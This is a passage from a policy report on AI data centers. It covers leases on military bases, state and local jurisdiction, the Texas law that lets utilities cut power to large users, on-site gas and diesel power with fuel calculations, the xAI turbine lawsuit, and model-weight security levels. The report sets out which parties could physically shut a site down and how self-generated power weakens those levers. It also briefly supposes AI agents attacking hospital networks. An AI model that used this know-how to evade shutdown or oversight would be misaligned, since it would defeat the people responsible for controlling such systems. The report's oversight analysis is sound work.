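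The November 2026 offer has a stronger security rationale. The Army's first preference is for hardened, physically isolated campuses for Top Secret work, built to the US intelligence agencies' standard for secure rooms, according to J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026). A military base is a sensible place for such a campus. The Army's second preference is for large AI data centers that use no more than 1.15 times the electricity their computers need. Bidders don't have to propose secret work, however, and the preference for it can't explain the earlier rounds, which were for commercial sites.

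The most commonly cited security benefit is backup power for the base. Cook reports that new Pentagon rules will require most bases to be able to run on their own for at least three months, far longer than the 14 days in the Army's offers. A power plant provides this benefit with or without a data center beside it, as the June offer shows. But the plant needs a buyer for its electricity during normal operation. The U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026) makes the developer responsible for finding that buyer, and a data center next door would be a convenient one.

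### Money, land and local opposition

The solicitations are most explicit about money. The Air Force says it "cannot afford to disregard or discount the value of any asset," and both services must charge at least fair market value for the land. Large tracts with a single owner also attract developers, who might otherwise have to buy from dozens of landowners.

Local opposition gives developers another reason to look at bases. OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026) cites Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, who says that in practice only local governments can reject a data center. Reason's *Expect the Data Center Backlash To Get Worse* (2026) cites a count of 20 projects canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local officials opposed them, twice the previous quarterly record. A project that faces a local challenge has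 about a 50% chance of being canceled, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

CoStar, which covers commercial real estate, says the federal policy is meant to bypass land shortages and "entitlement friction," the industry's term for delays in getting permission to build. This is a reasonable reading, but neither the Army nor the Air Force gives that reason. Both services ask bidders to consider the neighbors. The Army's first solicitation required a local outreach plan to assess "local sentiment and any risks or opposition." The Air Force wants bidders to show how they would protect the community's water and electricity supplies. Neither requirement lets residents block a project. The lack of bids at Arnold suggests that avoiding local zoning is not enough to attract developers.

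In terms of securitization theory, the military makes a security argument for these projects but does not have to persuade a town to suspend its rules, because it can choose land where some of those rules never applied.

### Which state and local laws apply

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and a state can't regulate the federal government's own activities unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal facilities in Kentucky, including Army bases, didn't need state air-pollution permits because Congress had not clearly required them. Congress amended the Clean Air Act the following year.

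A private company doesn't acquire the government's immunity just by renting government land. What a state can demand of it depends partly on the kind of jurisdiction that the federal government holds over the parcel:

- Under exclusive jurisdiction, the federal government holds nearly all lawmaking power. State laws that were in force when it took over generally continue until Congress replaces them, but later state laws apply only if Congress permits them or the state reserved the power to make them.
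- Under concurrent jurisdiction, state and federal governments can both make and enforce laws, and federal law prevails in a conflict.
- Under partial jurisdiction, the state has given up some powers and kept others, such as the power to tax.
- Under proprietary jurisdiction, the federal government owns the land but the state keeps its ordinary lawmaking power, as long as it doesn't interfere with federal functions or conflict with federal law.

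One base can include land under several kinds of jurisdiction, because the government often acquired the land in pieces over many years. A county official who wants to enforce a noise limit may first have to look up a deed from the 1940s to find out whether the county has authority there. Moving the base's fence could let her reach the data center's gate without an escort, but the land behind the gate would still be federal, and the same jurisdiction would apply.

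State environmental rules are more likely than local zoning to apply to private data centers on military bases. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court considered a private company mining in a national forest. It assumed that federal law prevented the state from deciding how the land should be used, but held that the state could still, in principle, require a permit to limit environmental damage. The case concerned laws about public lands, not military bases, so it is only a rough guide. Congress has also given states a large role in pollution control. A company that runs gas turbines on a base still needs any air permits that the Clean Air Act requires, and in most of the country a state or local agency issues them. An inspector checking turbine exhaust would therefore have a stronger claim to enter the base than a zoning inspector.

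The Army's first solicitation makes the tenant responsible for complying with "all applicable federal, state and local laws," including building codes. This clause doesn't bind the tenant to a zoning ordinance that doesn't apply to the parcel. To impose such an ordinance anyway, the Army would have to name it in the lease.

### The leasing law and environmental review

Both services lease the land under section 2667 of Title 10 of the US Code. That section covers property that the military doesn't currently need for public use but isn't giving up permanently. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. A lease can last longer than five years only if the head of the service decides that this would either promote national defense or be in the public interest. A 50-year lease for a commercial data center therefore doesn't need a security justification.

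Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, warned in DefenseScoop that a site on federal land might be exempt from local taxes, or complicate them, while requiring more local infrastructure. He thought payment in kind could make this worse. Section 2667 partly addresses the tax concern by letting state and local governments tax the tenant's interest in the property, which is different from taxing the land itself. A county still needs a state law that lets it collect the tax. Rent paid in kind, such as a new substation for the base, would not fund the county's roads.

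The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) also applies, and requires a federal agency to study the likely environmental effects of a major decision before making it. The Air Force says it will complete this review after choosing a company and before signing a lease. Residents may learn a good deal from the review about water, noise and emissions, and can sue if the agency skips a required step. But NEPA doesn't require the agency to choose the least harmful option. The Air Force will also collect rent from the project it is deciding on, and its officials don't have to face local voters, as a county commissioner who approves a data center does.

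### Eielson and San Diego

*Forget jets and helicopters* (Herbert, 2026) describes a Pentagon plan for up to a dozen "new military data centers" near Anchorage, Healy and Fairbanks. The label is misleading. According to G2Xchange (2026), which tracks government contracts, the Air Force's solicitation is for private commercial data centers, and bids may not include government purchases of AI services or power. Residents who hear that a data center is "military" may assume the armed forces need it and be more reluctant to object.

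One possible site near Eielson, outside Fairbanks, includes part of a military recreation area that local families use. WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reports that local leaders may be powerless to stop such projects, and that some are trying to balance their neighbors' concerns with the community's traditional support for the military. Even a mayor who could withhold a permit may hesitate to oppose the Air Force if her town depends on a base.

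San Diego has a similar problem. The federal government is interested in data centers on properties like the Navy's NAVWAR site, which is named after the service's information-warfare command. The city has been working on a data center ban that would apply to private land nearby, but *Trump Wants Data Centers on Federal Property Like NAVWAR Site* (Elmer, 2026) reports that City Hall would be nearly powerless to stop a data center on the Navy site.

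Outside a military base, local officials can make a data center's zoning approval depend on a noise limit, a cap on water use or access for city inspectors, and they can require the company to answer questions at a public hearing. If zoning doesn't apply on the base, the city can't use approval to impose these requirements. It can still hold a hearing, but the company doesn't have to attend. State public-records laws don't cover Army or Air Force files, so residents have to use the federal Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold a company's confidential business information.

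Cities keep some influence through the services they provide. The Air Force tells bidders in regulated utility markets to identify how local electric, gas, water and communications companies would support the project. A city that owns the water utility could negotiate limits on use before extending a pipe to the site. The Army's requirements are good for the neighbors, but they reduce a developer's need to bargain with them. Its first round required at least 100 megawatts of behind-the-meter power, so cutting off the grid supply might not stop the site. In November it asked for projects that use no more water than they replace, and that avoid aquifers in favor of sources such as recycled industrial water.

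### The military as landlord

Building on federal land also gives the federal government more power over a data center. The law firm Perkins Coie's guide *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) notes that the government may keep ownership, regulatory authority and inspection rights, and that tenants must often meet federal security and environmental requirements throughout construction and operation. The Army told bidders in its first round that the main lease terms were not negotiable, so it could demand a right to enter at any hour, regular reports on power and water use, or proof that staff have passed background checks. No federal agency has a general power to demand these things from a data center on private land.

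The military, as landlord, may also be able to close the site. Section 2667 requires leases to let the head of the service revoke them at any time, unless he or she decides that omitting this power would promote national defense or be in the public interest. Companies will probably ask for that exception. Bloomberg Government's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) reports that they are expected to invest billions of dollars in each Army project, and few lenders would accept a lease that officials could end whenever they chose. Pettyjohn worries that the government may never regain control of the land. The leases do end, and the Army requires tenants to restore the land before then, but the 50-year term is longer than most data center equipment lasts.

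The Army is independent of the company that runs the data center, so its inspections would count as outside oversight, but it also has a stake in the project. It wants the rent and the backup power, and it may be a customer too. An Army official who finds that the turbines exceed their permitted hours would have to weigh a complaint from the neighbors against the base's electricity supply. The conflict of interest would be greatest at a Top Secret campus, where the Army could be landlord, customer and guard, and where a state inspector might need a security clearance to enter. Some proposed AI treaties would keep large AI sites away from military facilities, partly so that foreign inspectors could visit without seeing unrelated secrets.

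The services could reduce these problems through the lease. It could name the state and local agencies that may enter, require the tenant to meet the county's noise limits, and require it to publish its water use. These terms would not make the site easier to attack. They would also fit easily with the Air Force's plan to move the fence, which would let inspectors reach the data center without entering the base.

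Congress can require such terms because the services' power to lease the land comes from a statute. Legislators are already considering conditions for data centers on bases, such as a House provision on foreign-made components. A rule about components would address sabotage through the supply chain, but it would not change the county's access unless Congress added a separate right to inspect. Shortly before the Army's November offer, the advocacy group Veterans for Public Lands went further and called for a nationwide pause on building data centers on public land.

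## The Texas power cut-off law and data centers with their own power

In 2025 the Texas Legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which lets utilities cut power to large new electricity users, including data centers, when the grid is close to failing. These users must install cut-off equipment before connecting to the grid. The law protects other customers from blackouts, but it does not authorize anyone to stop a data center because of what its AI is doing. A site with its own power plant could also keep running after the utility disconnected it.

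### What Senate Bill 6 requires

During Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, millions of Texas households lost power while industrial sites nearby kept running. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that Senate Bill 6 could prevent a repeat. He said one of the bill's aims was to keep large users from taking power at the expense of all other Texas customers.

Most of the standards in the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* apply to anyone who wants a new or larger connection to the ERCOT grid and would draw more than 75 megawatts at one site. The Public Utility Commission may lower that threshold. Applicants must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and show that they control the land. They must also tell the utility about any similar request they have made elsewhere in Texas that might lead them to drop this one.

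The cut-off rule applies to customers that connect directly to the grid's high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025. Their utility must have a plan for cutting their power during load shedding, and should coordinate the cut with the customer where feasible. Utility Dive gives 75 megawatts as the threshold for this rule too, but the provision contains no number. Data centers that connected earlier are exempt, as are industrial customers and natural gas facilities that the state classes as critical. The gas exemption is sensible because cutting power to gas facilities can stop the fuel supply to power plants.

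Large sites must also tell their utility about backup generators that can meet at least half of their demand but can't send power to the grid. The utility passes this information to ERCOT. In an emergency, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have the utility order a site to start its generators or reduce its demand. An operator with enough generators can therefore comply without switching off any computers. Emissions limits still apply, so a site that has used up its permitted generator hours would have to reduce demand.

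A separate, voluntary program will pay large users to cut demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. ERCOT and the commission were still developing it in July 2026, according to *Texas energy agencies want more authority over data centers* (Weber, 2026).

The law gives ERCOT much more information about these sites than it gives the public. Customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains from utilities under the connection standards is exempt from the state's public-records law. The commission must review a large user's plan to draw power directly from an existing plant next door, but only the companies involved, the local utility, ERCOT and the commission itself may take part, so neighbors cannot use the review to ask about noise or exhaust.

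### How Texas has applied the law

In July 2026 the commission decided one of the first cases under the law, about a 260-megawatt AI data center beside a wind farm. It was the second data center planned for the site, and the two together would draw about twice what the wind farm can produce. The developer, Crusoe, and the future operator, Ensign, argued that taking the whole second data center offline in an emergency would be disproportionate.

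The commission disagreed. According to Utility Dive, the data center must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes, by opening a physical breaker if necessary. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when practicable. The operator can't collect demand-response payments tied to the arrangement, because the commission treats the ability to shut down as a condition of connecting to the grid rather than a service to sell.

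Chris Talley, a co-founder of the energy-data company GridTracker, said the order means that a data center beside a power plant "now essentially requires full backup capacity," enough to run off the grid for a meaningful time. He called this an untested assumption, but a developer who expects the utility to disconnect the site still has a reason to buy generators that the utility can't switch off. Those generators help the grid, because a site running on its own power leaves more electricity for everyone else, but they also make disconnection less useful to an overseer who wants to stop the computers.

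In July the commission also approved "ride-through" rules for large users (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). Such rules require a site to stay connected during brief disturbances in voltage or frequency, so that many large users don't drop off at once. In September the commission adopted general connection standards that were softer than its March proposal, without a non-refundable connection fee and with more time to meet construction deadlines (DiGangi 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

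Governor Abbott's August order also denies a grid connection to any project that fails to meet the commission's and ERCOT's requirements, according to *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026), a note by the law firm Jones Day. The order covers projects waiting to connect, so it doesn't apply to a developer who never asks for a connection.

### Who may lawfully order a stop

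A Texas utility could rely on Senate Bill 6 to disconnect a data center only during a grid emergency, even if the site's AI agents were breaking into hospital networks. Otherwise, an official who wanted to stop the site would need authority from another law.

Courts have the most general power. A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, and can fine or jail people who disobey it. Someone first has to sue and show that the operator is probably breaking a law. For a quick order before trial, a US judge also considers whether the plaintiff faces harm that money can't repair, how the order would affect the other side, and the public interest. National security can weigh heavily at that stage. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits that lower courts had placed on Navy sonar training to protect whales, largely because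 the Navy needed realistic exercises.

A gas plant usually needs an air permit, and the agency that issued it can suspend or revoke it for serious violations, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to respond. Doing so stops the turbines, but it stops the computers only if they have no other source of electricity. The agency also can't use this authority where it has decided that no permit is needed.

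Emergency powers are faster but poorly suited to AI. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can ask a court to immediately restrain a polluter whose emissions pose an imminent and substantial danger, and can issue a short-term order itself if a court can't act in time. The Communications Act lets the president close facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war, but Congress wrote that power for telephone and telegraph networks, and it is unclear whether it covers AI data centers. The emergency powers in the British bill include isolating a network but don't explicitly include shutting down a data center.

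The European Union's AI Act comes closer to a power based on the AI itself. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses, and it can also demand information and evaluate models. But its power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled applies to what a company offers on the European market, so a developer could comply by ending its European sales and go on running the same model in Texas.

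### Who can physically bring about a stop

Operators usually carry out orders because their managers don't want to be fined or jailed. If the managers refuse or have lost control of their systems, an overseer has to turn to one of the site's suppliers.

| What stops | Who could stop it | What the site could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | The utility, by opening a breaker | Run on its own generators while they have fuel |
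| Fuel | The pipeline company or diesel supplier | Run on stored fuel, or on grid power if it has a connection |
| Network | The telecom companies whose cables serve the site | Continue training and other work that needs no outside connection |
| Cooling water | The water utility, or whoever controls the well | Run on stored water, or carry on if its cooling uses little water |
| Work by staff | The operator's managers and technicians | Nothing, if they shut down every system |

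The right choice depends on the danger. Cutting the network would stop an AI agent from attacking other computers, but it would not stop a training run. A large site often has cables from several companies, and all of them would have to cut their connections. Cutting the cooling water works only at sites that evaporate a lot of it, and it risks damaging the equipment. The staff can shut a site down most safely because they can first save work and move data such as a hospital's records to another building.

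Cutting grid power has long been the simplest way to control a data center from outside. The utility doesn't need to enter the site, its breaker works within seconds, and it has little stake in whether the AI keeps running. When a data center generates its own power, overseers keep all their legal authority, but they lose an independent company that could carry out an order to cut the power.

Outsiders can still switch off a site's generators if they can get in. Firefighters did this when Amazon's data center in the United Arab Emirates was on fire, but the operator had no reason to keep them out.

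### How much fuel a 100-megawatt site needs

Suppose a data center that constantly draws 100 megawatts has to run for two weeks without the grid, the period in the Army's latest offers of land. It needs

$$100\ \text{MW}\times 24\ \text{hours}\times 14\ \text{days}=33{,}600\ \text{MWh}$$

or 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. The US Energy Information Administration publishes the averages needed to turn this into fuel. A simple gas turbine burns about 11,000 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel for each kilowatt-hour, and a cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,036 Btu. The daily gas supply is therefore

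$$\frac{2{,}400{,}000\ \text{kWh}\times 11{,}000\ \text{Btu/kWh}}{1{,}036\ \text{Btu/ft}^3}\approx 25.5\ \text{million cubic feet}$$

A more efficient combined-cycle plant, which also uses the turbine's waste heat, burns about 7,600 Btu per kilowatt-hour and would need 17.6 million cubic feet of gas a day. Either plant has to get its gas through a pipeline. Even chilled to a liquid, two weeks' supply for the simple turbines would fill about 4.5 million gallons of tanks.

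Diesel is easier to store. A diesel generator burns roughly 10,300 Btu per kilowatt-hour, and a gallon of diesel contains about 137,400 Btu, so the site would use 75 gallons per megawatt-hour:

$$33{,}600\ \text{MWh}\times 75\ \text{gallons/MWh}\approx 2.5\ \text{million gallons}$$

Data centers commonly keep enough diesel for a day or two. Two days' supply for this site is 360,000 gallons. After that, the site would need deliveries of 180,000 gallons a day, or about 20 large tanker trucks.

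Fuel can therefore replace the grid as the point of control. A pipeline company can close a valve outside the fence, and 20 trucks a day have to use public roads, where they can be stopped. The main difference is that a utility's breaker stops grid power immediately, while a site with full tanks could run for two days or two weeks after its last delivery. Overseers who know the size of the tanks can estimate how long an order might take to work.

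Fuel records can also replace some of the information that the electric meter used to provide. The county inspector who couldn't learn how long the turbines had run could ask the gas supplier how much gas it delivered. If the supplier delivers about 25 million cubic feet a day and the turbines are simple-cycle, the plant is producing roughly 100 megawatts. She would need a legal right to see the figure, because a gas company owes its customers confidentiality too. A court that wanted the supplier to close the valve might have to bring the supplier into the case.

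Neither method works on every site. Solar panels with batteries need no deliveries, and a nuclear reactor can run for more than a year between refuelings, but reactors have a strong regulator that can order them to shut down.

### Why companies build their own power

The research firm Cleanview estimates that large data center companies have announced 90 gigawatts of behind-the-meter projects in recent years, according to the energy news outlet Latitude Media. One reason is that a grid connection can take years. A company racing its rivals to train a better model may pay more for electricity it can get sooner.

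On-site power also has security value because it can keep a data center running when a storm or cyberattack brings down the grid. Volt Typhoon's break-ins at utilities show that the threat is real. Hospitals and banks that rent space in the data center benefit too. Other electricity customers also benefit if the site disconnects from the grid when supply is short, as Senate Bill 6 encourages.

A gas plant beside a data center is only as reliable as its gas supply. During the 2021 storm, wells and pipeline equipment in Texas froze or lost electricity, and many gas-fired power plants ran short of fuel. A site with no grid connection also needs to buy spare turbines in case its own fail. For reliability alone, the best arrangement is usually a grid connection backed up by generators and stored fuel. The utility can then measure the power the site draws from the grid, although cutting off that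 power might not stop the site. A developer who goes without a connection is more likely to be saving time or avoiding utility rules than preparing for an attack.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, is the best-known example of a company building its own power supply to start sooner, rather than in response to a threat to the site. When it began work on its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, the site had a grid connection of only 8 megawatts. xAI brought in gas turbines to supply the rest and had the computers running in 122 days, Latitude Media reports. By late 2025 the grid could deliver another 150 megawatts, and xAI had removed most of the temporary turbines, keeping about a dozen permanent ones for backup.

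Colossus 2 gets power from a larger gas plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech for running 27 turbines there without an air permit. Together those turbines can produce 495 megawatts, according to ESG Dive. At full output they would burn about 125 million cubic feet of gas a day, by the same calculation as above. The plant had grown to 57 turbines by June, according to court filings cited in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

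The NAACP's lawyers say the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, which would make it one of the largest sources in the country. This figure is based on the equipment's potential emissions, not measured emissions.

The case depends on whether the turbines are "mobile." Mississippi's environmental agency decided that they didn't need the permits a power station does because they arrived on trailers. The NAACP answers that each one weighs 200,000 pounds and is over 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026). In January 2026 the EPA clarified that such turbines need permits before they run. In March the state approved permits for permanent turbines at the site, which xAI expects to finish in early 2027, Our Tupelo reports. Latitude Media describes the March decision as permission for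 the temporary turbines, but Our Tupelo's account fits better with the state's view that the temporary turbines needed no permit.

On May 6 the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines until they had permits. The following month, the U.S. Department of Justice asked to join the suit and have it dismissed. In *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), it argued that the NAACP threatened national security by trying to cut off power to AI that supports military operations.

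Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a declaration supporting the motion that the military used xAI's Grok model during the war with Iran and that it helped American forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. He said that if Colossus 2 lost its power, xAI could no longer train improved versions there, and the military would find it harder to keep pace with adversaries. In the passages that ESG Dive quotes, Stanley describes harm to future versions of Grok but doesn't say that the version in use would stop working.

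The military interest may be real, but an exemption from the permit rules is a poor way to protect it. A permit would require better pollution controls and would not expose the computers to any enemy. The declaration may have helped an attacker more, since it publicly linked a named power plant to a data center that trains models for the military. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote a letter supporting the motion that argued for investment and jobs instead. In ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, a lawyer for the NAACP said that the government was protecting wealthy technology companies and that its motion had nothing to do with national security.

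So far the courts have sided with the NAACP on whether the case may continue. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers, describes two rulings in October:

- The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals refused to pause the case, although xAI had told it that the military relied on Grok for targeting in a current conflict.
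- On October 19 the district court let the government join the suit but not end it. It found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would allow the government to dismiss a citizen suit on its own.

Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government tried again four days later, filing a complaint that asked the court to declare that the suit can't proceed over its objection. On October 30 Judge Debra Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her finding that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's air-quality plan.

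That removes xAI's main defense, but it doesn't require xAI to turn off the turbines. By early December, seven months after the NAACP requested an injunction, no decision on the request appears to have been published. The security argument may carry more weight in that decision, because Judge Brown can consider the Pentagon's needs when she weighs the public interest, as the Supreme Court did with the Navy's sonar. Those needs had little bearing on whether the law allows the suit. If she waits until the permanent plant opens, the request may no longer matter.

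The case matters for outside oversight because the state regulator, and then the federal government, sided with the company, which left a citizen suit as the only remaining route for that oversight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that nearly every major federal environmental law has a similar citizen-suit provision, so a government power to dismiss these suits would affect far more than data centers.

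Colossus 2 also shows that a company can escape one overseer and become subject to another. Because xAI burns its own gas to power the site, the NAACP can use the Clean Air Act to ask a judge to turn off that electricity, which could stop the computers. The Act would give the NAACP no way to do this if Colossus 2 ran entirely on grid power.

### West Virginia's microgrid law

West Virginia's House Bill 2014, passed in 2025, encourages data centers to build microgrids, which are local networks of generators and users that can run apart from the main grid. The bill removed a state requirement that microgrid districts use only renewable energy, so they can burn gas or coal. It also stops counties and towns from restricting certified microgrids and data centers.

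Here legislators invoked security from the start, citing China and cyberattacks, according to The Regulatory Review. A microgrid is a reasonable answer to cyberattacks on the public grid, but taking away a county's power to limit noise doesn't protect any computer from hackers. It may get the site built sooner, which has more to do with the argument about China. The law also had an economic purpose. Half of the property taxes from these data centers goes toward cutting the state income tax, and 30% goes to the host county.

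A dispute in Tucker County, West Virginia, shows how little neighbors may learn about a proposed power plant. In 2025, Fundamental Data applied for an air permit for a gas plant, with diesel as a backup fuel, between the towns of Thomas and Davis. The company blacked out much of the public copy of its application. The state's Department of Environmental Protection accepted the redactions as confidential business information and later granted the permit.

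The company gave commercial rather than security reasons for the redactions. The Clean Air Act bars companies from keeping emissions data secret, but residents also need equipment details to check the emissions estimates. Because the 2025 law limits what the county can demand, the state air permit is one of the few remaining places to ask for those details. The redactions limited the public's oversight much more than the department's, since the department had the full application and could enforce the permit.

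### Federal proposals for off-grid power

In January 2026 Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the DATA Act, which would exempt new power systems from federal electricity regulation if they serve large new customers and have no connection to the public grid. His arguments were mainly about speed and cost. He said the bill would keep the United States ahead in AI without raising other customers' bills. Supporters point out that grid rules exist largely to protect other users of the grid, and that a plant with no connection to those users can't cause them a blackout.

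This is a good argument for exempting off-grid plants from rules about grid stability, but not from reporting. A federal agency that knows nothing about a plant can't tell a court how much power the data center uses, how much fuel it stores or who delivers the fuel. Congress could keep the exemption but require the owner to report those facts. It could also require a fuel shutoff outside the fence, much as Texas requires cut-off equipment before a large user connects to the grid. The shutoff would need the same protection from saboteurs as the rest of the site.

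An off-grid gas plant exempt from electricity regulation would still need any air permit the Clean Air Act requires. Other bills could weaken that requirement. Chow (2026) reported in *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'* that environmentalists say a bipartisan permitting bill before Congress would make gas-powered data centers easier to build. For a data center with no grid connection, the air permit may be the only document that shows outsiders how large the power plant is.

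## Protecting model weights from state attackers

To stop a spy from copying model weights, a company has to isolate the computers that hold them and let very few people near those computers. Walls, guards and backup power can keep a data center running, but they don't prevent copying. Restricting access to the weights affects outside oversight more directly than physical barriers do, because evaluators usually have to use an AI system to find out whether it is dangerous.

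### What a thief gains

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a team led by Sella Nevo at RAND, a US research institute, explained why weights deserve special protection. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, an expense a thief can skip by stealing a model's weights. To run the model, the thief needs its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per 750 words of output. He can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring.

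At least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked, but no public evidence ties either leak to a foreign government. The public record is probably incomplete. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* notes that most AI companies don't have to report security incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had acted alone. Chinese state hackers can also stay hidden for a long time, as Volt Typhoon did at the Massachusetts utility. The threat is therefore credible, even though no state is confirmed to have stolen leading weights.

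Attackers can sometimes steal weights without hacking, by gaining physical access to the hardware. Many companies rent space in shared data centers, and Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese tenant's equipment could stand inches from an American developer's. A technician with regular access could plant a listening device or swap a component.

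Protecting the weights doesn't stop every kind of copying. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that Chinese companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a process called distillation (Townsend 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Locking the server room doesn't prevent this, since the copier can pose as a customer. Research ideas are also harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, according to a follow-up report from RAND.

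### RAND's five security levels

Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Guarded data centers, visitor logs, mandatory outside security reviews |
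| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, restricted software interfaces, elite outside teams that try to break in |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, logs protected in hardware, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

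The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have authorized access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

If only a few dozen people may have free access to the weight files, each outside evaluator among them would take a place that an engineer wants. RAND suggests easing this conflict by having people use the model through an interface that won't let them copy it, since most work with a model doesn't require free access to the weights. Evaluators who work this way need not count toward the limit.

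RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security agencies.

### A draft standard for the top level

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from leading AI companies, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026 (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its main use case is a company close to fully automating AI research, whose most valuable models may do more work internally than for customers.

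The whole SL5 network has no connection to outside networks. Within it, the weights stay in "weight enclaves," groups of computers that are isolated even from the rest of the company's secure network. Each enclave must be in a single building. Its chips run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.

All equipment on the network sits in hardened rooms with no wireless devices and, unless a safety code requires them, no windows. Shielding keeps electronic signals from leaking out, and interlocking doors stop a visitor from slipping in behind an employee. Staff in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter without an escort, and two of them must always be present. Everyone else, including suppliers, needs an escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do.

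Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. If a model's weights take up $S$ bytes and the connection carries $r$ bits per second, copying them takes

$$t=\frac{8S}{r}$$

seconds. The draft doesn't set a limit, but suppose it were 100,000 bits per second. A one-terabyte model would then take 80 million seconds, or about two and a half years, to copy. A thief could save time by compressing the weights, and RAND's experts argued over whether such limits work without crippling legitimate use. Their great advantage is that they slow a theft even if nobody detects it.

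The SL5 design is for internal work, and it can protect a model that stays inside the company much better than one that millions of customers use. A public chatbot has to send out far more data than internal work requires, and a company that keeps a second copy of the same weights on less secure servers gives attackers an easier target.

### How far AI companies have come

No company met SL3 in September 2024, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). In a May 2025 talk, *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

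That same month, Anthropic announced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model. It listed more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve certain actions. Anthropic designed them to stop criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable states or the most sophisticated insiders. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had moved some of its technology onto isolated computers and restricted which employees could discuss sensitive projects. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended that the whole industry adopt SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, but it did not claim to have reached that level itself.

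None of these companies claimed to have reached SL5. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's view that SL5 was out of reach without government help. The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its team is building mock SL5 data centers with leading developers, according to MATS, a research training program. But *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, says that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before companies reach SL5.

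Outsiders have little basis for checking any of these statements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) finds that the common security standards were not written for AI training, so companies improvise and have no proven way to assess the result. A US rule of January 2025 would have set safeguards for storing weights, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead. The SL5 draft would let a company's own security chief certify its facilities, though Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification gives outsiders very little assurance, because a late certification may delay a product launch and the security chief works for the people who want the launch.

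A company can't publish every detail of its defenses without helping attackers, but it could let an independent team inspect them and publish the security level the defenses reached. RAND recommends outside security reviews from SL2 upward, so a company that shuts out every outsider goes against RAND's advice.

### What a sealed network does to outside testing

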